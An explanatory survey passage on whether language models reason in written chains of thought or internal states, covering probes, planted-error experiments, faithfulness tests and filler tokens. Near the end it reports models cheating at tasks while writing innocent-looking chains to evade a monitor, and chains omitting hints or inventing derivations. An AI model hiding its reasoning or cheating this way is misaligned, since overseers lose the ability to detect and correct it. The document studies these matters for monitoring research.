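# Whether language models reason in words or in concepts

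## What it would mean to reason in words or in concepts

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous collections of writing to predict what text comes next. Such models can answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Many of them write out steps before answering a difficult problem, much as a person might on paper, and models often get more answers right when they do this.

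The steps a model writes out may or may not be its reasoning. To produce text, the network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and some of those lists may represent things (a spider, the number 86, the Spanish language) whether or not the matching word appears. The reasoning might happen in the words, with the network mainly getting from one written step to the next. It might instead happen in the lists of numbers, in which case the words record it only partly or not at all. On some questions there may be no reasoning, because the answer was in the network's training text.

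The dispute has an older form in cognitive science, where an influential school described the mind as a system that stores and manipulates symbols, internal items that stand for objects, events or relations. Language models have no such explicit store. Keller and Eisenmann point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that these models represent information as lists of numbers, and that neither their design nor their training directly rewards symbols, so anything symbol-like inside them must have emerged on its own. The question also matters in practice, because developers who monitor a model by reading its written steps need those steps to contain the reasoning.

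### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the input into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries.

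The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer takes the current vector h, computes an update F from h and the vectors at earlier positions, and outputs h + F. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than the identity of its token. Higher up, it reflects context. For example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

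After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. A chain of thought is the series of tokens that a model writes this way before its answer, each of which becomes input for the passes that follow.

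### Two places to keep an intermediate result

Some questions require a model to find a number first and then do something with it. The model can write the number as a token, or it can represent the number as part of a vector in the residual stream and never write it in the text.

A model's internal activations and the text it writes differ in which layers can use their contents. Within the network, information moves to deeper layers and later tokens, never back to earlier layers. Layer 10 therefore cannot use a result that first forms in layer 40, either at that token or at any later one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that a transformer can carry information from later layers back to earlier ones only by writing it as tokens, which the next pass takes in at the first layer.

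*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without that return path from deep layers to shallow ones. A user told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred took a day off work, pulled out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, the model assumed a river bank, but when the user then asked whether the bank would have an ATM, it said this was highly likely. Drawing on tests of a smaller model, the paper argues that the network settles on "river bank" only in its deep layers, so the shallow layers that process the later question still have the ambiguous word to work with. Newer models make this error much less often. The example is also imperfect because the model's first reply contained the words "river bank", which the model then ignored. The paper reports a similar failure in a guessing game,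 where Gemini 3 wrote in its chain of thought that it had chosen 42, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42. Writing a result down makes it available to later passes but doesn't ensure that they use it.

Writing also lets a model carry out more steps in sequence, because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper, whereas writing a chain of tokens sends the information through one pass per token, in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the longest possible sequence of simple operations between one token and the next is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the total length of the text in tokens. This bound is 11,662 at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only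 20. Useful silent computation may be far shorter, but a pass of that size still has room for a problem of two or three steps, provided that each result is ready early enough for the remaining layers to use it.

### Three routes to radon

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, contains a convenient test case: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires one unstated fact (the age) and then a second that depends on it (the element). A model could get from Tesla to radon in at least three ways.

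The model could have memorised the association between Tesla and radon. If the question, or a passage that mentions both, appeared in the training text, the model may go straight from one to the other without the intermediate step of 86. This is a shortcut, which reaches the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) guards against shortcuts by leaving out questions whose starting subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

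The model could instead write out the steps, first that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. The forward pass that produces "radon" can then read the 86 from the text.

The remaining possibility is silent reasoning, in which a state standing for 86 forms somewhere in the model's layers and leads it to answer "radon" at once.

All three routes give the same output, so the correct answer alone cannot tell them apart. They come apart when someone changes the intermediate. Element 79 is gold, which gives the following predictions:

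| Route | Someone edits a written 86 to 79 | Someone swaps an internal 86 for 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised association | Still radon | Still radon, since no 86 took part |
| Written steps | Gold | Gold, if the swap comes after the model has read the number |
| Silent intermediate | Still radon, if the model wrote an 86 it did not need | Gold |

If the answer follows the change, it depends on the step or state that was changed. An internal swap can change the answer even when the model depends entirely on its written steps. The model must turn a written token into a vector before using it, so it will have an internal 86 when it looks up the element. A successful internal swap is therefore evidence of silent reasoning only if 86 was not in the text. The editing test can also mislead, because a model that notices the planted 79 may correct it and still answer radon.

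### What would count as a concept

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. An internal state that leads to the right answer must also meet this definition to count as a concept. Concepts in this sense don't match words one to one. One word, such as "bank", can express two concepts, and a network may have a concept for which people have no word.

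From here on, a state counts as a concept if it meets three requirements that experiments can test: it stays the same across different wordings, replacing it with another state changes the output accordingly, and it can combine with states it has not been paired with before.

For the number 86, staying the same means that "the age at which Tesla died", "eighty-six" and "the atomic number of radon" should all produce a recognisably similar state. The replacement requirement is the swap from the table: put in 79, get gold. Combination asks for more. The same state should also serve a different question, for instance who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus Tesla's age at death. The answer is Wole Soyinka, who won in 1986, and with 79 swapped in it should become Odysseas Elytis, who won in 1979. A state that produced radon but was useless for the Nobel question would be a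 link on one particular path from Tesla to radon, and calling it "the number 86" would overstate what it does. (Philosophers have a stronger relative of this requirement, systematicity, on which whoever can think one combination of concepts can also think its rearrangements.)

Other writers have proposed similar criteria. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports an internal pattern that predicts how a model treats incoherent sentences, but would call the pattern a "concept" only if it generalised to new rule systems, held up across domains and models, and played a causal part in the model's judgments. The philosopher Harding requires that a representation carry information about something and that the system use that information for the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria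 and argues that tying representation to one task makes the notion less general, so it explains less. Requiring a state to work with new partners partly answers this objection, since the state must then work in several tasks.

A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. In experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that exchanging one country for another inside the model often changed the answer as expected, while exchanging number words worked poorly. The model may represent small numbers elsewhere, or the vectors the researchers used for the swap may not match how it stores them. So if researchers tried to replace 86 and the model still answered "radon", that would not prove that the model hadn't represented 86.

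### Why finding information is not enough

The easiest way to look for an 86 is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors. If the probe can predict from the vectors that the number is 86, the information is there. But this is only a correlation. The model may not use the information, or the probe may have detected something else that occurs along with it.

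Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a case where a probe can pick up the word a model is about to write rather than its final answer. Other researchers had trained probes to predict a model's final answer partway through its chain of thought, and success seemed to be a sign that the model had already decided. Han and colleagues used puzzles with several candidate answers and stopped just before the chain first named a wrong candidate. They then fitted two probes of the same design, one for the upcoming candidate and one for the final answer. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe for the upcoming candidate was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Anyone who tested only where the upcoming candidate was also the final answer would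 have mistaken a prediction of the upcoming word for evidence of a decision. On a related model with different questions and a different probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming word, and Han and colleagues could not identify what reversed the order.

A model's vectors can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a model will call a statement true or false. They broke the model's vectors down into thousands of components, called features. The features the probe relied on most and those the model's own answer was most sensitive to overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features from the overlap flipped the model's answer on up to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

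The Claude experiments include an even plainer case. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage without naming the language, and could read "Spanish" off its internal states in every task they set. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. Asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task. The readout looked much the same in both tasks, and only the swap showed which task depended on the internal state being read.

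Researchers therefore need interventions, in which they change one part of the text or of the internal state and observe what happens to the output. Interventions need controls, because almost any large disturbance will alter an answer. A targeted change has to affect the output more than a random change of comparable size, and the model must still produce sensible output afterwards. Tiwari and colleagues checked both. Their random removals had almost no effect, and every reply was still a valid "True" or "False".

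### Latent states, written steps or more computation

The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, April 2026) sets out the possible answers as three hypotheses about what is mainly responsible for a model's multi-step reasoning.

- H1: internal states carry the reasoning. The written chain is a partial interface, which sometimes reports those states and sometimes disturbs them.
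- H2: the written chain carries the reasoning. Internal states are necessary to produce it, but the visible sequence of steps is what matters.
- H0: most of the gain comes from extra serial computation. More passes, more search or more attempts help, and it matters little whether words or internal states fill them.

The three hypotheses make different predictions. If H2 is right, changing the meaning of a written step should change the answer, and giving the model the same amount of extra computation without that meaning should help less. If H1 is right, changing internal states should redirect the reasoning even when the text is missing or misleading. If H0 is right, a matched amount of extra computation should recover most of the benefit in either format. Many published experiments cannot distinguish these hypotheses. For example, comparing a model with and without a chain of thought changes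 both the text and the amount of computation.

Wang argues for H1 as the default working hypothesis, but explicitly not as a verdict for every task. He gives most weight to interventions with matched computation and treats evidence from probes alone as suggestive. His own experiments compared three types of method with total computation held equal. Methods that act on internal states did best on school mathematics problems, methods based on written steps did best on questions that required a visible plan for retrieving documents, and methods based on additional computation did best on harder mathematics where search helps. No type did best on a programming test. The leads were modest, between 1.9 and 3.4 points of accuracy, and the document task favoured H2 from the start because success partly depended on the written plan. The results do support the idea that different hypotheses can be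 true of different tasks.

H1 is also a weaker claim than "models reason in concepts". All of the reasoning could happen in internal states, and those states would still fail the test above if they worked for only one wording or one kind of question.

For some tasks, there is a mathematical argument that a model needs the content of its written chain. He and colleagues consider problems such as finding the combined effect of a long list of shuffles of five objects, applied in order. A model that writes down the running result after each shuffle can solve this at any length. For one standard version of the problem, they show that no transformer limited to a fixed number of passes can do better than guessing once the list is long enough, and that the same is true if the chain is replaced with anything that ignores its content, such as a row of dots. Small transformers that they trained on such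 problems solved lists of up to 128 items with their chains and fell to chance without them. These results are evidence against the simplest reading of H0, in which any extra tokens would be enough. They support H2 only in part, because the proof requires each token to build on earlier ones but doesn't require the chain to be readable by a person. The Tesla question has only two steps, far below this limit, so only experiments can determine which route a model takes to radon.

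## A wrong step planted in the written reasoning

If a model depends on the steps it writes, a wrong step should lead it to a wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Anthropic's Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, adding mistakes to them and paraphrasing them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found how much the answer depended on the chain varied widely between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the same work, in which the model still answered 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" was missing from a chain about the square root of 144.

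Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that whether the written reasoning matters depends on how difficult the task is for the model. When the reasoning contains a wrong step, the model mostly still reaches the right answer on questions that are easy for it, but tends to follow the wrong step to a wrong answer on hard ones.

### Altering a step and forcing the model to continue

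Jia and Mu started from questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, located a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, and deleted everything after it. The model then had to continue from the altered step as if it had written that step itself. In one of their examples, the original step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The altered version reads "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12." The model can then do one of three things:

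- Bypass: it concludes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7.
- Self-correction: it writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7" and returns to 8.
- Error propagation: it concludes that she has 12 apples.

The questions came from three standard benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains puzzles and language tasks such as logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. The alterations to GSM8K chains changed a number or an operator. In MMLU and BBH chains, they changed the argument, for instance by ruling out the correct option or reversing a conclusion. In a chain about mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy, one step was changed to read that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus, a different part of the cell.

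Forcing the model to continue from the altered chain makes it less likely to solve the problem again from the beginning than showing it the chain and asking for an answer in a new message. But the model can still re-solve the problem without writing it out, because the question remains in its input. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, describe this in terms of probabilities. If z is the question, x the chain and y the answer, an ordinary model draws its answer from p(y | z, x), which depends on both the question and the chain. If all of the question's influence went through the chain, this would equal p(y | x), and changing the question while keeping the chain fixed would not change the answer's probability. They trained models to rely more on their chains and blocked attention from the answer back to the question. Even then, some information can bypass the words, because the model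 computed the vectors at the chain's positions with access to the question, and those vectors can carry information that the text leaves out.

Sorting the continuations was harder than the apple example suggests. Jia and Mu used a simple set of rules and had another language model judge the unclear cases. The line between bypass and self-correction depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Across four versions of those instructions, the share counted as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Whether the error propagated is a much steadier measure. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations for error propagation and agreed every time, and their labels matched the published ones in 96.2% of cases. The comparisons below therefore use error propagation.

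### How often the error carries through

The table gives the share of continuations in which the planted error led to a wrong answer. The figure in brackets is the model's accuracy on the same benchmark without interference.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
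| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Google's Gemma almost always recovered on the school mathematics problems, usually without mentioning the error. It must have got the right number from somewhere other than the altered step, perhaps by rereading the question or by redoing the calculation without writing it out. It recovered much less often on BBH. Errors planted a quarter of the way through the chain propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors planted three quarters of the way through, partly because more of the remaining steps could build on an early error.

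The BBH figure is probably too high. The human annotators found that the scoring software had marked some correct continuations wrong, often because it took a stray letter "A" as the answer. In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, they counted 6 propagated errors, compared with 11 in the published labels. They found 4 in 27 on MMLU and none in 8 on GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stays the same, though these samples are very small.

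The comparison within MMLU is more convincing because all its questions have the same format and were altered in the same ways. Gemma answered 93% of the high-school psychology questions correctly, and planted errors propagated in 7.5% of continuations. In college mathematics, where it answered 36% correctly, they propagated in 52.2%. The annotators agreed with every MMLU label they checked on whether the error had propagated, so the scoring problem does not affect this comparison.

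Meta's Llama shows the same order across the benchmarks, with higher rates on each. The DeepSeek model, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, fits the pattern less well. Its errors propagated least on MMLU, and much less often on GSM8K than with Llama, although its accuracy on GSM8K was lower. Jia and Mu suggest that its training gave it a habit of checking its work. They also kept only its longer answers, which changed the mix of questions. They altered the numbered steps that this model writes after its main block of thinking, so that block may still have contained an intact solution for it to copy. They describe the DeepSeek result as a contrast to the other two models rather than a clean replication.

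Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so it is specific to that model, and the rates don't transfer to other models. Most of BBH may be as easy for a flagship model of 2026 as GSM8K is for Gemma, in which case the newer model would ignore many of the errors that Gemma followed. The experiment also can't separate subjects that are hard because they require more steps from those that are hard just because they were rare in the training text.

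### Whether difficulty explains nearly everything

The benchmark comparison has an obvious weakness, which is that only GSM8K received numerical changes. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. They inserted text into GSM8K chains that asserted a wrong answer, and changed numbers in the chains for several harder tasks, including the BBH task of multistep arithmetic. The results for the two mathematical tasks were:

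| Kind of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They then fitted a regression to all 28,584 continuations, predicting whether an error propagated from the kind of change and the difficulty of the task. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance, the kind of change for 0.8%, and the interaction between them for 0.4%. (Explained deviance is the improvement in fit over a regression without these predictors. The 98.8% is thus a share of what the predictors explain, which may be much less than all the variation in the outcomes.)

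The table appears to conflict with the claim that the kind of change hardly matters. On multistep arithmetic, a changed number was more than three times as likely to propagate as changed text, a difference of 45.9 percentage points. From the easy task to the hard one, the propagation rate rose by 60.6 points for numerical changes but only 12.1 for text changes.

The regression misses this because it sorted tasks into four levels of difficulty, with multistep arithmetic alone at the top, and that level contained only numerical changes, according to an appendix. With no other changes at that level to compare them with, the regression attributed the jump to 64.5% to difficulty. When Jia and Mu merged multistep arithmetic with the rest of BBH, the interaction's share rose to 2.0%. That is still small, but numerical changes on multistep arithmetic make up only about 3% of the continuations, so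 even a very large effect there would barely affect the total. Ranking multistep arithmetic as the hardest task is also odd, because text changes propagated there less than half as often as on BBH as a whole.

Jia and Mu acknowledge the difference within multistep arithmetic, and their explanation is that a changed number spoils the computation only if the task is arithmetic. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, changes to numbers propagated slightly less often than changes to text. The size of the numerical change had little effect. Adding 1 to a number in multistep arithmetic led to a wrong answer in 68.1% of continuations, about as often as doubling it and adding 3.

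A better summary might be that an error propagates when the altered step supplies something that the next step needs and the model can't easily get elsewhere. On GSM8K, Gemma can apparently recover the correct total without writing it out when the written one is altered. In a long calculation it often can't, so it has to use the written total. The model can more easily ignore a sentence that states a wrong answer, because the calculation doesn't need it. On this account, difficulty still matters a great deal because it determines how much the model can recover without written steps, but the content of the altered step matters too.

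The results for Llama support half of this. Numerical changes propagated in about 78% of its continuations on multistep arithmetic and about 12% on GSM8K. The test of text changes on GSM8K failed because, in 97.7% of cases, Llama treated the inserted assertion as its final answer and wrote nothing more.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The models in this experiment have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar link with difficulty in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They left the chains unaltered and instead measured how early the model's final answer was available.

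They did this by training a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal vectors, by interrupting the chain and making the model answer at once, and by asking another language model to judge from the text so far whether the chain had indicated an answer. On a version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the chain, well before the answer was clear from the text. The paper calls much of the chain performative because the model kept writing steps towards an answer it could already give. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the chain went on.

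Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose along the chain. A gap of zero between the probe and the reader of the text means that their accuracy rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so even on the hard questions the model's answer could be read from its internal state noticeably earlier than from its text. The probes alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the forced answers showed the same pattern. Stopping the chain as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

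An early answer shows that the model could do without the rest of the chain, but this is not quite the same as bypass, because a planted error might still mislead the model. Still, both early answers and planted errors indicate that models need the written steps least on easy questions, and *Reasoning Theater* extends this finding to models of a more realistic size. It also found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to have the answer available earlier on MMLU, as one would expect if difficulty is relative to the model.

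### Planted errors and a model's own errors

In all these planted-error tests, someone other than the model made the mistake, and Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They placed an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of a model's thinking, then let the model finish its thinking and give a separate final answer. With three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, the error usually carried through to the end of the thinking, yet the final answer was correct in 55% to 78% of cases. In one case, the thinking ended at $20 but the final answer was the correct $18. These models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on a harder set of mathematics problems.

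These recoveries don't seem to come from memorised answers, because they also occurred on new problems the researchers had made. They even occurred when the researchers hid the question and left the model only the corrupted reasoning, perhaps because that reasoning still contained enough information to reconstruct the problem.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The smallest DeepSeek distillation ended its thinking with a wrong result on 17.5% of the unaltered GSM8K problems, and gave a correct final answer to about one in nine of these. Phan and colleagues take this to mean that planted errors trigger a checking mechanism that the model's own errors do not.

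A simpler explanation for much of the difference may be that planted errors usually fall on problems the model can solve, whereas its own errors fall on problems it can't. Jia and Mu explicitly kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. A high rate of bypass therefore doesn't show that a model would get past its own errors. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may look unlike anything the model would write, so the model may be reacting more to the strange text than to the role of the altered step. The tests do resemble some real situations, such as when a model receives a wrong result from a search tool or another model.

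Researchers have had mixed results when trying to control recovery by changing a model's internal vectors. A probe on Gemma's vectors predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether an error would propagate, but the model's behaviour did not change when Jia and Mu pushed the vectors along the probe's direction. Pushing along eight directions at once changed about a quarter of the cases in which errors had propagated. Phan and colleagues took the average difference in internal vectors between runs where a model recovered from a planted error and ordinary runs. Adding this difference to the model's vectors made it better at spotting mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. So some internal state contributes to catching errors, but it need not be the one that best predicts whether an error will propagate.

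### Whether the text reports what caused the answer

A chain can be load-bearing and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer, and this is a separate question from whether the answer would change if the chain did. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
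- Causal dependence: the answer results from the stated reasoning and not from some other source.
- Completeness: the chain discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logical correctness.

Barez and colleagues' running example is a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 cm next to the right angle. A correct chain finds the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the chain leaves out the true cause of its answer. Soundness differs from the other three conditions because a model that reasons badly could still describe its reasoning faithfully. Barez and colleagues concede this but still treat all four conditions as necessary.

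Planted errors mainly test the first two conditions. To test completeness, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer and check whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same place, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

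Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints to MMLU and GPQA questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or contained in the question's metadata. Where a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the chain mentioned the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains did 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, and chains that left out the hint tended to be longer. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more, but its chains mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

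Young repeated the test with the same six types of hint on 12 open models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and type of training predicted this share better than size did. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not hold for all reasoning models.

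Any single rate is hard to interpret, though. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The type of hint matters even more. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. And a high rate would only show that the chain mentions the hint, not that the rest of it is accurate.

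A low rate does show that chains can omit something that changed the answer. Sometimes the model also writes made-up reasoning in its place. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from earlier work at Anthropic, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4, but an analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

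### Comparing the chain with the direct answer from inside

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for the relation between the chain and the answer in the model's internal states. They ran five open models on each question twice, once with a chain and once without. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the vector at the answer position into features. They call these features concepts, which is a looser use of the word than in the previous section. They then removed the features active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer dropped.

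The drop was large for the shared features and close to zero for the same number of features chosen at random from the rest. The two ways of answering therefore seem to rely on some of the same internal states. But the amount of overlap was a poor guide to its importance. For questions with above-average overlap, the chance of an above-average drop was only 8% higher relative to the baseline. Some of the shared features that mattered to the answer had no counterpart in the words of the chain.

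Two features of the study limit what we can conclude about reasoning from this result. Wang and colleagues included only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which excludes questions where the chain changed the answer. They also compared the two runs at the point where the model was about to give that answer, so some of the shared features may represent the answer itself. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability however the model had reached it.

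### A chain can be needed without being a full report

Some researchers argue that the evidence of unfaithfulness doesn't address the purpose of a chain, which is to serve as working memory on hard tasks. The model needs the written steps to reach its answer, even if they leave things out. For example, it may need a list of running totals to complete a long calculation, though the list doesn't show how it did each addition. If asked to explain an addition, the model may describe a method it did not use. Gemma's results on multistep arithmetic fit this argument, as does the proof by He and colleagues that a transformer cannot solve some problems without the content of its chain.

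Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought may be necessary on complex tasks, and they suggest judging faithfulness task by task. They still hold that a chain is not an explanation until someone has tested it, since a model may write in the same format whether or not it is using the steps to reach its answer. This seems right for explanation, but monitoring a model for bad behaviour requires less. If the model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing parts of it down, a monitor can read those parts even if the chain leaves out other things.

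How long that remains true depends partly on training. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that chains could reveal when a model was cheating at its task. But they found that when training penalised what the monitor found, models learned to write innocent-looking chains and kept cheating. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability for that model. A monitor has even less evidence on tasks that a model can do silently, because the model doesn't need to write the relevant steps.

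## Dots, invented tokens and vectors in place of words

Besides planting an error in one written step, researchers can replace all the words with a row of dots, tokens from an invented vocabulary, or vectors that never become tokens. If a model does as well with one of these as with written steps, it didn't need the steps to be in a human language. If it does as well with dots, it needed only the extra computation that more tokens allow, not any content in the steps.

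### What extra tokens can add

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone calls out three swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 5 and 3. The ball moves to position 2, then 5, then 3. A model that writes "2, 5, 3" makes only one small update per token, because on each pass it can read the ball's last position from the text.

A model that must answer immediately can still do some of this in parallel. One layer could combine the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth, the next layer could combine those results, and so on. In this idealised scheme, eight swaps take three layers and a thousand take ten. But a model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list will need more than it has.

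Adding dots doesn't remove this limit. Each dot gives the model another position to compute at, but the dot is the same whatever the earlier passes computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a generated token can. Dots therefore add only parallel computation, while generated tokens can also add serial computation.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add. Their results depend on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

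- With no steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. On a standard but unproven conjecture, the cups problem is outside this class.
- With about log n steps, it gains very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any specific problem where so few steps would help.
- With about n steps, it can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. This includes the cups, where the machine needs only five states, one for each position of the ball.
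- With a number of steps that grows as a power of n, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

The proof of the positive results constructs a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it generates. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation. The limits on what a transformer can do hold without these assumptions. The positive results only show that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them.

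*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers that store numbers at low precision. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. The paper also reports that chains of thought greatly improved accuracy on combining permutations, a general version of the cups problem, especially for models with few layers.

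Like the proof by He and colleagues, none of these theorems requires the tokens to be readable.

### Intermediate results behind a row of dots

Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as dots. In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can nevertheless learn to benefit from them.

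One task gives the model a list of digit pairs, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and asks whether it contains three pairs whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. Here the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The model can use each dot to add two items from the list, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes the triple. The work at one dot doesn't depend on the result at another. A small transformer with four layers reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, it did much worse on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

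The dots helped only after special training. Pfau and colleagues had to include written chains in the training data that broke the problem into independent sums, so that the model could learn to do the same work at the dots. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach this. Most human reasoning has that form, so they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

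More recent models do benefit from filler, without being trained to use it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that Ryan Greenblatt found this in several Gemini and Claude models. For example, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states they could examine. They put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

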